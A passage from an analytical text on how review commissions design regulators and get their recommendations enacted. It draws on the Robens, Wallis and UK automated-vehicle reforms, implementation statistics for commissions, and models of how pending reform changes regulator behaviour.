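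The committee spent much of its effort on the boundaries of the new authority, such as whether it should include the pollution inspectors. Some critics thought the committee's diagnosis was obvious. In a Commons debate (Hansard 1973), one speaker said that anyone with a fortnight's experience in a steelworks or car plant could have given the committee that diagnosis in ten minutes. That may be fair about the apathy and the unreadable rules, but such experience would not have settled the questions about boundaries.

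Others objected to the results. Brodie (2025), in *Work and Health*, reviews a book whose subtitle calls the period since Robens fifty years of regulatory failure, and praises its analysis of "stark deficiencies" in Britain's current arrangements. Defenders such as the British Safety Council credit Robens with replacing a tangle of statutes with one Act for all workers (*How Robens super charged the safety system*). Deaths at work are also far below their 1974 level, partly because mining and heavy industry have declined.

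Neither side has much evidence about the merger itself. A single regulator can fail because it has too few inspectors or relies too heavily on employers' goodwill, and bringing back seven inspectorates would solve neither problem. Later governments did change some of the committee's boundaries. The air pollution inspectors left the Executive in 1987, and the nuclear inspectors became a fully separate regulator in 2014.

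### Wallis and regulation by objective

Australia's financial regulators also had a confusing division of work, but the argument there was more openly about which institution should be in charge. The Reserve Bank supervised banks, a federal commission supervised insurers and pension funds, and state-based bodies supervised building societies and credit unions. Banks were increasingly selling products that competed with those of insurers and fund managers. In May 1996, the government set up an inquiry under Stan Wallis. One of the main questions in its discussion paper, published that November (Financial System Inquiry, 1996), was whether the central bank should be the prudential regulator, which monitors whether financial institutions can meet their promises.

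In its *Submission to the Financial System Inquiry* (1996), the Reserve Bank of Australia had already called the idea of a single "mega-regulator" fundamentally flawed. Its first argument was that the idea lumped together two kinds of regulation. Prudential supervisors examine an institution to reduce the chance that it becomes insolvent. Disclosure rules apply to a product and require its seller to tell customers, for example, that an investment may fall in value. The bank saw no merit in giving both jobs to the same body.

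Its second argument concerned moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they expect somebody else to bear the losses. If one government regulator covered every financial product, the public might think the government guaranteed them all. Institutions would then gain little by being safer than their competitors, and taxpayers might have to pay when one failed.

The inquiry accepted something close to the first argument, but the Reserve Bank still lost its supervision of banks. Banking Day's *Recap* describes three "peaks", each with a different objective. One regulator would handle prudential safety for all types of institution, a second would cover conduct and disclosure, and the Reserve Bank would remain responsible for system stability and payments. The existing competition authority would handle most competition questions.

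This structure ruled out the three main alternatives.

- Keeping regulators for each industry would have left similar products under different rules. The inquiry expected the market to keep changing and wanted arrangements that would still work when it did.
- A single regulator for everything would have combined prudential supervision with consumer protection. These can conflict, because publishing a bank's misconduct may protect its customers while weakening confidence in the bank.
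- Making the Reserve Bank the prudential regulator of all institutions would have sat badly with its own warning about moral hazard. People would probably be even quicker to assume a guarantee if the supervisor was also the bank that could create money.

The Financial System Inquiry also treated efficiency as a criterion, which made its task different from that of Robens. It pointed out that a regulator concerned only with safety would impose strict rules and intervene often, leaving the public with lower returns on savings, more expensive credit and less competition.

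Dividing regulation by objective creates a coordination problem, because the same bank answers to several regulators and each has information that the others need. *Coordination and Accountability* (Australian Treasury, 2019), an online copy of a chapter of the inquiry's final report, recommends that the law let the three bodies exchange confidential information and that a Council of Financial Regulators help them co-operate. The council was a forum for discussion, so it could not force a decision if the regulators disagreed.

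The inquiry did less well on the last step of the method. Hogan and Sharpe (1997) argued that key proposals rested on assumptions about how financial markets and institutions work, which the inquiry had not tested against present or likely future conditions. The inquiry could have tested them against past failures, such as the collapse of the Pyramid building society in 1990.

### How the Wallis structure fared

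Wallis worked quickly, delivering the final report in March 1997, ten months after the Financial System Inquiry began. The government announced its reforms that September, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and an expanded conduct regulator opened in July 1998. The inquiry mostly rearranged existing powers. Its members avoided some large subjects, and the *Final Report* made no specific recommendations on monetary policy, tax or general company law.

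The first complaints were about the levies that companies paid to fund APRA. Money Management's *Wallis stocktake* reports that the companies objected to the short time for consultation and to the inclusion of transition costs. Some argued that taxpayers should share the cost because supervision benefits the public, but the government rejected this.

A harder test came in 2001, when the insurer HIH collapsed less than three years after APRA opened. An advisory council also compared the reforms' intended results with their actual results after five years. According to Bright Law's *Financial System Review*, the council suggested that the competition authority could take over from the Reserve Bank in setting the fees that banks charge each other on card payments. That work had arguably been with the wrong regulator, given the logic of dividing regulators by objective.

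Many people credit Ian Harper, a member of the Wallis inquiry, with the decision to take bank supervision away from the Reserve Bank. After the global financial crisis, East & Partners' *Harper believes it is time for another inquiry* reported that he would consider "killing his baby" and returning some of that work. He wanted a fresh examination of what Australia needed, but he was not calling for the Reserve Bank to become the sole bank regulator again. In CEDA's *Financial system inquiry needed*, he said the system wasn't broken but that Wallis had designed it for a different era.

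Another government inquiry, led by David Murray, reported in 2014 and kept the basic structure. This is some support for Wallis, though keeping a structure is also cheaper than replacing it. Mondaq's *The final report of the financial services Murray Inquiry* lists stronger independence and accountability for regulators among the inquiry's aims. The Hayne royal commission examined the same regulators a few years later.

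### Automated vehicles and regulation over a product's life

When the government asked the two Law Commissions to review the law on self-driving vehicles, almost no existing regulator had a remit to defend. British road law was based on the assumption that a human driver controlled the car and could be punished for driving it badly. The dispute was about whether the person in the seat, the manufacturer or the company running the service should be responsible when software was driving.

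The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, made the request in 2018, according to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* (2022). The Commissions held three consultations by the end of 2020. They received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to IAAF's *Law Commission publishes report on autonomous vehicles* (2022).

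The resulting scheme needed bodies to decide whether a vehicle could drive itself, monitor it on the road and find out why accidents happened. The Scottish Law Commission describes two new regulatory schemes, one for authorisation before use and one for regulation in use. Each authorised vehicle would have a company, called an "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how it drove. If a vehicle had no human ready to take over, a licensed operator would also have to oversee its journeys.

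The Commissions moved away from several simpler arrangements, for different reasons.

- Keeping the person in the driving seat responsible would have been unfair once that person no longer controlled the car. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* explains that the company would face regulatory sanctions instead.
- Approving vehicles once, before sale, would have missed faults that appear only on real roads or after a software update. The in-use regulator fills that gap.
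- Relying on companies' own assurances would have left nobody outside to check them. Under the scheme that Burges Salmon's *Automated vehicles* sets out, an operator submits a safety case, a structured argument that its service is safe, and the authorisation authority assesses it.
- Making victims prove who was at fault could have left them in long disputes about software. The Commissions kept an existing rule under which the insurer pays the victim directly.

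Investigating accidents separately from punishing companies also avoids a conflict of duty. An official who approved a vehicle has a reason to conclude that the approval was sound. Companies may also be more open with investigators who are trying to find a cause rather than build a case against them.

### Who received the new powers

The Commissions published 75 recommendations on 26 January 2022. The government introduced a bill in November 2023, and the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. The Act follows the Commissions' division of functions. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* describes its provisions for authorisation, continuing regulation with powers to monitor safety data, and independent investigation.

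But a law can divide functions without creating independent bodies to perform them. Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test and must also enforce the rules against misleading advertising. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) says that the department's own agencies will probably do this enforcement in practice.

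The department also wants the industry to grow. When it announced rules for driverless passenger services in April, the Department for Transport promised both strict safety standards and "significant economic opportunity" (*Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026). A reviewer following the fourth step would mark this as a possible conflict of duty. The independent investigators and a requirement that Parliament approve the safety principles that guide the minister both reduce the risk, but a minister could still lean towards approval in a borderline case.

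The Act has taken effect slowly. In January 2026, many of its provisions were still not in force, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, although companies planned to test driverless cars in London that year. The government published regulations on passenger permits in April and on advertising in July, and consulted on the safety principles until September. In October, the trade association techUK expected the remaining consultation around the turn of the year, according to its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

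Some critics say the most important details are still missing. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that insurers need a vehicle's data to show whether a human or the software was driving, and that later rules will have to settle how insurers get that data. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that the draft safety principles do not expressly cover cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring.

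The government has replied that cyber resilience does not need to be a separate principle, which may be reasonable because other parts of the framework can deal with it. techUK supports keeping the principles short but has asked for a public guide showing where the framework deals with each major concern. Such a guide would be the third step of the method, done for the public after the Act had passed.

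### What the method cannot settle

A review body can apply all six steps well and still be unable to resolve a disagreement about values, such as how safe automated vehicles must be. Allowing them on the road once they drive better than the average person might save lives sooner, while a stricter rule would delay vehicles already safer than many human drivers. The Law Commissions left ministers to set the standard, and Parliament chose that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than the average.

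The same vehicles could also reduce deaths overall while killing more cyclists. According to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), the draft principles say that vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. Officials still have to decide what counts as disproportionate, and they can't do that from crash statistics alone.

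Review bodies can weigh criteria differently even when the evidence about structures is the same. Wallis treated competition and efficiency as important reasons for reform. Harper later said that the financial crisis had shifted the balance towards stability. A commission that cared mainly about stability might have left bank supervision with the Reserve Bank in 1997, on much the same evidence.

The Robens committee wanted most safety rules to sit outside the main Act, in regulations and voluntary codes that experts could update quickly. It admitted that Parliament would lose some direct control, but argued that this was inevitable because Parliament didn't have time to examine so much technical detail. Someone who valued parliamentary control more could accept every fact in the report and still want MPs to vote on more of the rules.

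The sixth step has a different limit, because it needs failures to examine. The Robens committee complained in its report that much of Britain's safety law had followed disasters that nobody had foreseen, including the thalidomide births and the collapse of a coal tip at Aberfan. It wanted the system to "look to future possibilities as well as to past experience". This advice is sensible but leaves open which possibilities to prepare for, so a commission may design its structure around the one its members find easiest to imagine.

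A review body can test regulatory structures by working through an invented failure. It might suppose that a software update makes thousands of cars misread the same road sign, then ask who would notice first, who could order the cars off the road and how long each step would take. The exercise can expose a missing power or a regulator that would learn of the failure too late. It can't show how likely the failure is, and the people who write the scenario can easily make their preferred structure look good. A review body should therefore ask opponents of its preferred structure to write some of the scenarios.

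A review body can also recommend a structure that collects the missing evidence once it is running. For example, the Automated Vehicles Act requires the minister to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year. This approach works best when early failures are small enough to learn from. A commission on frontier AI would have to plan for the possibility that the first serious failure is catastrophic.

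## How recommendations become law, or fail to

After a review body reports, ministers may reject a recommendation, the legislature may not pass it, or it may pass but never come into force. The success rate therefore depends on whether one counts recommendations accepted, enacted or in force, and defenders and critics of review bodies can quote whichever figure suits them.

### Accepted, enacted and in force

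Suppose a commission makes 40 recommendations. The government accepts 32, the legislature passes provisions for 20, and provisions for 12 are in force five years after the report. The commission's success rate is 80% if we count recommendations accepted, 50% if we count those passed, and 30% if we count those in force. All three figures treat every recommendation as equally important, so even 30% overstates the commission's success if its main proposal was a new regulator that the legislature never approved.

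Recommendations can take ten years to come into force. According to the Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a 2016 recommendation on Christmas savings clubs and similar schemes became law in 2024 and took effect only in January 2026. An assessment after five years would have counted it as a failure.

The figures also depend on definitions. One example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to propose a strategy against cyberattacks. It made 82 recommendations in March 2020. A successor project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, grades the government's progress every year, but the think tank's figures are hard to reconcile with one another.

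- In March 2025, Nextgov's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission turns five years old* (2025) relayed its claim that Congress and the executive branch had adopted 80% of the recommendations.
- On 9 October, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Recipe for Success* (2025) put the implemented share at three-quarters.
- On 22 October, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) put the fully implemented share at about 35%, down from 48% a year earlier.

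The 80% is probably the earlier 48% plus the 32% that the graders called "nearing implementation". That category includes recommendations in bills that have a clear path to approval but have not passed.

But part of the fall from 48% to 35% was real. Nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations lost that status in a year when the government cut cyber diplomacy and science programmes and left important posts without stable leaders. A reported success rate should therefore include its date as well as its definition of success.

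### What researchers have measured

The longest series of figures covers the Law Commission of England and Wales. The Commission published 262 law reform reports between 1965 and March 2026, and counts 171 of them (65%) as implemented in whole or in part. Ministers had accepted another 31, but 25 of these were awaiting implementation and ministers had decided not to implement the other six. In total, ministers had accepted about 77% of the reports at least in part and rejected 12%. The rest were awaiting a response or had been overtaken by events.

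These figures overstate how much of the Commission's work is in force, because a report counts as implemented if the government has carried out any part of it, or has accepted it and started work. Many of the reports deal with subjects such as trusts, insurance and arbitration, on which political parties rarely have fixed positions. Reports on who should regulate a powerful industry would probably be implemented less often.

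Nobody has a comparable figure for British public inquiries. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, studied 68 inquiries active between 1990 and 2017. The Institute's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* repeats the study's best-known finding, that only six of them received dedicated oversight from a select committee. A department can act on recommendations without a committee watching it, so this figure doesn't measure implementation. *The future of public inquiries* (Warwick, 2024) reports that the Institute counted 2,625 recommendations over the period, but that a lack of formal tracking makes it hard to tell which of them the government carried out.

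The National Audit Office found in 2018 that the government had accepted around 45% of the recommendations from the inquiries it examined, as Civil Service World reported. Some departments could not prove that they had taken any specific action. The auditors could readily find information on progress for only four of the eight inquiries in the sample that made recommendations, according to Public Sector Executive.

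The auditors' 45% is a share of recommendations, while the Law Commission's 77% is a share of whole reports, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Inquiries also produce long lists of recommendations. *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded*, in the Solicitors Journal, cites a later count by the Institute of 3,175 recommendations from 54 inquiries, or about 59 each.

The political scientist Jordan Tama has done the most thorough American work. His 2011 book covered 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. To measure success, he checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one to five.

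*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012) contains reviews of Tama's book and Tama's reply. The median commission scored 2.95, and the 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61. Commissions had more influence if they were created in response to a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress created them, and if their task was narrow. Tama thinks executive commissions do better because they start sooner and their members disagree less.

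The Foundation for Defense of Democracies takes approximate rates from his work. Executive commissions appointed after a crisis get about half of their recommendations implemented, and commissions without a crisis get around 31% fully adopted. By its own count, the Solarium Commission reached 58% within two years, although its task was broad and no crisis had prompted it. But that figure includes partial implementation, and the commission's former staff are not neutral judges.

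Tama's *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013) later extended the data to January 2009. He used the data in his 2014 article *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, which explains why a crisis alone often doesn't produce reform. Many people may want reform but disagree about what it should be, and a bipartisan report gives them a single proposal to support. He adds that commissions often recommend centralising policy, so presidents can use them to gain power over agencies.

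Loch Johnson, a reviewer in Holsti and colleagues' roundtable, doubted the interview scores. Paul Bremer's commission on terrorism scored 3.08 and the Aspin-Brown commission on intelligence scored 2.78, even though about a year and a half later the government had adopted none of the Bremer commission's principal recommendations. Johnson also pointed out that some scores came from as few as two interviews. His objection is fair, although he had a personal interest in the comparison because he had worked for the Aspin-Brown commission.

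Amy Zegart found that intelligence commissions in the 1990s had little influence. Tama attributes the difference from his own findings partly to her stricter test, which required recommendations to be implemented rather than just adopted, and partly to the lack of a major crisis in that decade. He expects commissions on domestic issues to have substantial influence after crises too, but he hasn't tested this. His rates are probably too optimistic for a commission that wants to regulate companies, because it will face organised opposition that few national security panels meet.

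### Did the commission make the difference?

Governments may appoint commissions when they already intend to act, and the implementation rate will then be high even if the commission changed nothing. Glenn Hastedt notes in Holsti and colleagues' roundtable that Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sponsored the commission on the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut to advance reforms he favoured. The rate is likely to overstate a commission's influence most when the executive appoints it after a crisis, because the president wants to be seen acting and also chooses the members. Tama found this group of commissions the most successful.

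The same bias probably helps the Law Commission. Departments sponsor its projects, some contribute to the cost, and they are unlikely to pay for answers they don't want.

Selection can also lower the rate, since a minister who appoints a commission to gain time has no plan to act on its report. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Better evidence comes from reforms that people in power initially opposed or ignored. The idea of a single director of national intelligence dates to at least 1971. Congress did not create the post in the three years after the September 11 attacks, then did so within five months of the 9/11 Commission's report. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) reports that President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed the changes. The crisis had not changed, so the report probably mattered. But it also came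 out during a presidential election campaign, which made it harder for either party to refuse.

In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency, but the press and the new administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on the proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created a department that combined some 22 organisations and 180,000 employees. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission. One aide's opinion doesn't prove that, but the commission did give Lieberman a detailed proposal to start from.

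### Three American commissions

The 9/11 Commission, the base-closure commissions and the 2010 fiscal commission all had respected members from both parties. They differed most in what would happen if Congress did nothing.

| | 9/11 Commission | Base-closure commissions | 2010 fiscal commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain the attacks and recommend changes | Choose military bases to close | Reduce the federal deficit and debt |
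| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Executive order |
| Sitting legislators among the members | None | None | 12 of 18 |
| If Congress did nothing | No reform | The closures went ahead | No reform |
| Outcome | Intelligence Reform Act of 2004 | Closures in all five rounds | Congress never passed the plan |

The 9/11 Commission could rely only on persuasion. Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator on the commission, recalled that he and others decided against minority opinions because they would have weakened the report. An earlier joint inquiry by the congressional intelligence committees had published harsh dissents and attracted little public support. The commissioners also kept campaigning with private money after the commission closed, and in December 2005 they graded the government on 41 recommendations, giving it a D or F on 17 of them.

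Congress adopted the commission's main proposal only in part. According to Johnson in Holsti and colleagues, the Defense Department complained that a strong civilian intelligence chief might neglect military operations, and legislators stripped the new director of meaningful power over budgets and staff. Tama replied that the director had still improved co-operation between agencies. Another proposal led to a board to protect privacy and civil liberties. In 2012, Hastedt described the board as virtually invisible under both Bush and Obama.

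The base-closure commissions had much less persuading to do. Under the law that governed the last four rounds, the Pentagon proposed a list, and the commission checked it against published criteria and could change it. The president had to accept or return the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the list by joint resolution within 45 days. The president could veto that resolution, and opponents would then have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In 2005 the House defeated such a resolution by 324 votes to 85. Members who were losing a base could vote to save it, knowing the closures would still go ahead.

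In January 2010, a bill to create a fiscal commission whose plan Congress would have had to vote on won 53 votes in the Senate, seven short of the 60 it needed. President Obama then set up a commission by executive order, but the order could not force Congress to vote on the commission's plan. He required 14 of the 18 members to approve the final recommendations, so any five could block them. In December, 11 voted in favour, three fewer than required.

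A former director of a presidential commission wrote for the Hoover Institution that the 11–7 vote for such a controversial package surpassed all reasonable expectations. But the 12 sitting legislators split evenly, while five of the other six members supported the plan. Tama argues that the split was predictable because the legislators faced their usual partisan pressures, and that Obama might have done better to appoint respected former members of Congress. He also blames the lack of any sense of crisis and the plan's direct effect on people's living standards. In March 2011, 64 senators signed a letter supporting measures like the commission's, but a year later the House rejected a budget modelled on the plan by 382 to 38.

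A base-closure rule might have saved the fiscal plan, but the Senate would not accept even a guaranteed vote. Members of Congress had agreed that some bases should close, but they disagreed about whether to raise taxes or cut benefits at all, so they had much more to lose from a procedure that might force that choice on them.

### The devices that carry a report into statute

A unanimous report helps, but more than two-thirds of the commissions that Tama studied issued one, and many of those reports still had little effect. Members can reach agreement by leaving out the hardest questions. Members of the Solarium Commission weighed whether a divisive proposal was worth provoking minority opinions that outside critics could exploit. How leaders divide the seats also affects the result. Democratic leaders chose six of the ten members of the inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, and those six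 alone approved its final report, according to Just Security. With an even split, the Democratic appointees would have needed at least one Republican appointee's vote for a majority.

Draft legislation saves time when an opportunity to pass it comes. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of legislative proposals. Its *Legislative Proposals* explains that staff prepared them after the final report. Nine months after the report was published, 22 provisions became law in the annual defence bill. The staff admit that they were lucky. The pandemic had disrupted other groups' lobbying, and the commission's text was ready when legislators were looking for material to put in the bill. The National Security Commission on AI also offered draft text.

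Serving legislators on the Solarium Commission helped get its recommendations into that bill. Senator Angus King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Representative Jim Langevin chaired a subcommittee of its House counterpart. Legislators did not do the same for the fiscal commission, probably because both parties had firm positions on taxes and spending, while neither had a settled one on cybersecurity. Members of Congress make useful commissioners if they control a relevant committee and their party has no settled position on the subject.

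A legal duty to respond puts some pressure on ministers, but they can neglect that duty. Since 2009, British law has required the Lord Chancellor to report to Parliament every year on what the government has done about Law Commission recommendations. But one edition of the UK Government's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* covered five years, from January 2018 to January 2023. The latest covers a single year, so compliance has improved. Ministers have promised less for public inquiries. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* says that they will examine how best to make the response to recommendations more transparent and accountable.

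Follow-up works better if somebody has the time and money for it. After the inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, the Commons health committee held its own investigation. The health department published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later, according to the Institute for Government. In the United States, by contrast, Harold Brown of the Aspin-Brown commission told Tama that "we didn't make a big push" for its proposals. A body that dissolves on publication can't promote its proposals unless its members work unpaid or find a sponsor.

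Parliament has an expedited procedure for Law Commission bills, but it wouldn't help with a contested regulator. A bill qualifies only if it is uncontroversial, which in practice means the front benches of all parties in the House support it in principle. Twelve bills have used the procedure since 2009, including one as a trial.

### Which devices suit a new regulator

The base-closure procedure is the most powerful of these procedures but is hard to use to create a regulator. To close a base, the Pentagon mostly had to carry out a decision with money and staff it already had. A regulator that can fine companies or stop them from releasing a product needs a statute that defines its powers, penalties and appeals. In the United States, both chambers of Congress have to pass that statute, so a commission's draft cannot become law if Congress does nothing.

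The Environmental Protection Agency was created in 1970 without Congress passing a bill. On the advice of a council on government organisation, President Nixon sent Congress a plan for the agency that would take effect unless either chamber rejected it. But such a plan could only transfer powers that other agencies already had, and Congress let the president's authority to submit these plans lapse in 1984. If Congress restored that authority, a president could use it to merge offices that already work on AI, but not to give them licensing powers that none of them has.

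A guaranteed vote by a fixed date is more realistic, but Congress would have to decide whether to allow amendments. Amendments could let legislators remove the new regulator's powers one by one and leave it too weak to do its job, but banning them would make legislators more likely to reject the whole bill. Congress has already created coordinating offices that are too weak. CyberScoop credits the Solarium Commission's suggestions with creating the office of the national cyber director, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies complains that the office can review other agencies' cyber budgets but can't align their spending or resolve conflicts between their regulations. A simple count of the recommendations that became law would treat both this office and the intelligence director as successes.

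Draft text is the most helpful way for a commission to show what legislators remove from its recommendations. If it publishes the clauses that give a regulator its powers, money and independence, anyone can compare them with the bill. The commission should also say which clauses depend on each other. A duty to test models before release, for example, would have little effect without a power to obtain them. Hastedt suggested in Holsti and colleagues' roundtable that organisational changes are much harder to implement than changes to budgets or personnel. The commission's members should therefore expect to keep working on implementation after the vote.

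In Britain, the government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so its promise to introduce a bill matters more than any procedure for voting on one. Acceptance of a recommendation means little without that promise. Ministers accepted the Kingman review's proposal for an audit regulator, for example, but never legislated for it. A review body there should ask the government for a date for the bill as well as a response to its report.

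### The objection to binding votes

Elected members are supposed to decide what the law says. When they must accept or reject a whole package, they can't decide on its parts separately, and when their silence counts as consent, they can avoid deciding at all. Voters then have trouble knowing whom to blame for the result.

Supporters reply that legislators choose the procedure themselves and can change it. Tama defends commissions more generally, calling them "an instrument, rather than a betrayal, of democracy". He argues that party conflict, disputes between committees and the need for 60 votes in the Senate prevent Congress from passing compromises that many voters would support. When he wrote, about 40% of Americans called themselves independents, and he expected most of them to like proposals that cut across party lines.

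This reply works well for base closures, where members disagreed only over the local costs, but less well when members disagree about the goal itself. Many independents usually vote for the same party, and a proposal can combine ideas from both sides and still lack majority support. A forced vote on the design of a federal AI regulator would also leave out the question of whether to have one.

There is also a practical reason to let legislators amend the bill. A closed military base needs little more from Congress, but a regulator needs funding every year and usually Senate approval for its leaders. Members who think a procedure forced the regulator on them can cut its budget or leave its top posts empty. A regulator might therefore last longer if legislators had debated and changed the bill that created it, even if it began with fewer powers than the commission wanted.

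## How pending reform changes what a regulator does

While legislators decide what to do with a commission's report, the existing regulator still has to inspect companies, open cases and answer complaints. Its staff know that the agency may soon lose powers, merge with another body or close. Reform can stay pending for years, as it did after Hackitt's appointment.

A regulator threatened by reform could become timid, or it could become stricter to show that it deserves to survive. The companies it regulates may change their behaviour before it does. Researchers have mostly studied reorganisations that had already happened, so much of what follows about the period when reform is pending rests on theory.

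### Six channels of influence

| Channel | Likely effect on regulation | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing or pre-empting legislators | Stricter or more lenient, depending on what legislators want | New rules and stated priorities |
| Protecting the agency's reputation | Stricter, at least in public | Large fines and well-publicised cases |
| Avoiding cases that may not finish | Fewer complex cases and more quick ones | The size and expected length of new cases |
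| Staff leaving | Slower and less expert | Vacancies and stalled investigations |
| Managers' time going to the transition | Slower, especially on new work | Postponed projects |
| Companies delaying compliance | Weaker, unless they expect a stricter successor | Companies' own spending and conduct |

A regulator can pre-empt a reform by adopting part of it. If critics complain that it publishes too little about its inspections, it can publish more, which gives legislators less reason to act. This only makes sense while the decision is still open. Once a legislature has voted to close the agency, changing its practices won't save it, although individual officials may still want to impress whoever will hire for its successor.

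Concern for reputation also fades once the decision is final. While the review is still taking evidence, an agency with a reputation for weakness has a reason to announce a large fine. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the agency has improved, because its routine inspections, which get no publicity, could be getting worse at the same time.

Staff departures do the most damage when the people who leave are the hardest to replace. Experienced investigators usually have the best offers elsewhere, often from the companies they regulate, and uncertainty about the agency's future makes those offers more attractive. Britain merged its foreign and development ministries in 2020, and Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* lists the loss of the people the new department most needed among the merger's problems. That evidence comes from a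 completed merger, but employees can start looking for other jobs as soon as they hear that one is planned.

Companies may wait as well. A firm required to build an expensive reporting system might hold off until it knows whether the requirement will survive, and a firm under investigation might stall in the hope that the regulator will be abolished before the case ends. But a firm that expects the next regulator to be tougher has a reason to settle now and fix its problems early.

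Pending reform can affect a regulator through several channels at once, and one effect can hide another. A regulator that wants good publicity and is nervous about long investigations might open many small cases. Its annual report would then show a rise in cases, even though it had stopped pursuing the misconduct that does the most harm.

### How agencies anticipate legislation

*Congressional Influence on Bureaucracy* (Ferejohn and Shipan, 1990) sets out political scientists' standard model of the first channel. In the model, the agency sets policy first and Congress reacts. The agency knows which policies would provoke a new law, so it can change course without Congress passing anything.

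In the basic version, the agency sets a policy, and a congressional committee then decides whether to release a bill on the subject or keep it off the floor. If the committee releases a bill, the full chamber can amend it freely, so the final bill matches what the chamber's middle member wants. The committee therefore has to choose between the agency's policy and the chamber's.

Suppose that a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and that the players' favourite positions are as follows.

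**0** lenient · · · **4** chamber · · · **6** committee · · · **9** agency · **10** strict

Each player wants the rule to be as close as possible to its own position. A bill would end at 4, two points from the committee's position, so the committee will tolerate any rule within two points of that position.

| Rule the agency sets | Committee's distance from the rule | Committee's distance from a bill at 4 | Result |
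|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 | The committee releases a bill, and the rule drops to 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | The committee gains nothing from a bill, and the rule stays at 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | The committee blocks any bill, and the rule stays at 7 |

The agency would like a rule of 9 but sets it at 8, the strictest rule it can keep. If an election moved the committee from 6 to 5, a bill at 4 would be only one point away from the committee, and the strictest rule the agency could keep would fall to 6. The agency would loosen its rule by two points even though nobody had introduced a bill or held a hearing.

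The pressure can also make an agency stricter. If the agency preferred a rule at 2, the original committee would release a bill against any rule below 4, so the agency might as well set the rule at 4 itself. To predict how a regulator will respond to a review, one therefore has to know what the legislators who control the outcome want.

The mere prospect of reform can change what a regulator does. Suppose, in the same example, that the agency has to fix its rule before the election and doesn't know whether the committee will stay at 6 or move to 5. A rule of 8 leaves it one point from its favourite position if the committee stays, but five points away if the committee moves and releases a bill. A rule of 6 leaves it three points away in either case. The rule of 6 is therefore better on average if the agency thinks the committee is more likely than not to move.

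This logic makes influence hard to observe. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (*Regulation*, 1982) uses the Federal Trade Commission to argue that Congress steers agencies through incentives as well as through hearings and investigations. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of student notes on related research, lists three sources of those incentives: the agency's budget, the threat of active oversight, and control over appointments. If a committee holds no hearings, the agency may already be doing what the committee's members want, or the committee may have stopped paying attention.

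The threat of legislation has to be believable, though. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Ferejohn and Shipan*, an agency may not fear legislation if it knows that its committee is sympathetic. The same is true if a friendly president is willing to veto the bill. In either case, the agency can stay closer to the policy it prefers.

Statistical tests of whether agencies respond to the current Congress have given conflicting results. Wikisum's *Shipan* describes a 2004 article that uses a model of this kind to explain why. In the example above, an agency that prefers 7 can set the rule at 7. If the committee then moves from 6 to 5.5, the strictest safe rule falls from 8 to 7, which still allows the agency's rule. A researcher who looked only at that agency in that year would conclude that Congress had no influence over it.

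The model fits a dispute over one rule better than it fits a plan to replace the regulator. It assumes that the agency knows what everyone wants and that Congress can pass a bill easily. A commission on regulatory structure makes both assumptions doubtful, since nobody knows what it will recommend and any resulting law may take years. The agency also has more at stake when it could disappear. Its leaders might try to save it by giving up much more than the model predicts, or they might conclude that nothing will help and carry on as before.

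### Why a threatened agency may avoid long cases

Suppose that a hypothetical regulator has a constant 3% chance of being abolished each month, and that abolition ends every open case. A case that needs 24 months then has a 97% chance of continuing through each month, so its chance of finishing is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%.

A savings clause preserves existing cases, rules and duties when one regulator replaces another. If it transfers 90% of the interrupted cases to a successor that completes them, the long case finishes about 95% of the time (48% under the old regulator, plus 90% of the remaining 52%).

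| Length of case | Chance of finishing without a savings clause | Chance of finishing with one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 83% | 98% |
| 12 months | 69% | 97% |
| 24 months | 48% | 95% |
| 36 months | 33% | 93% |

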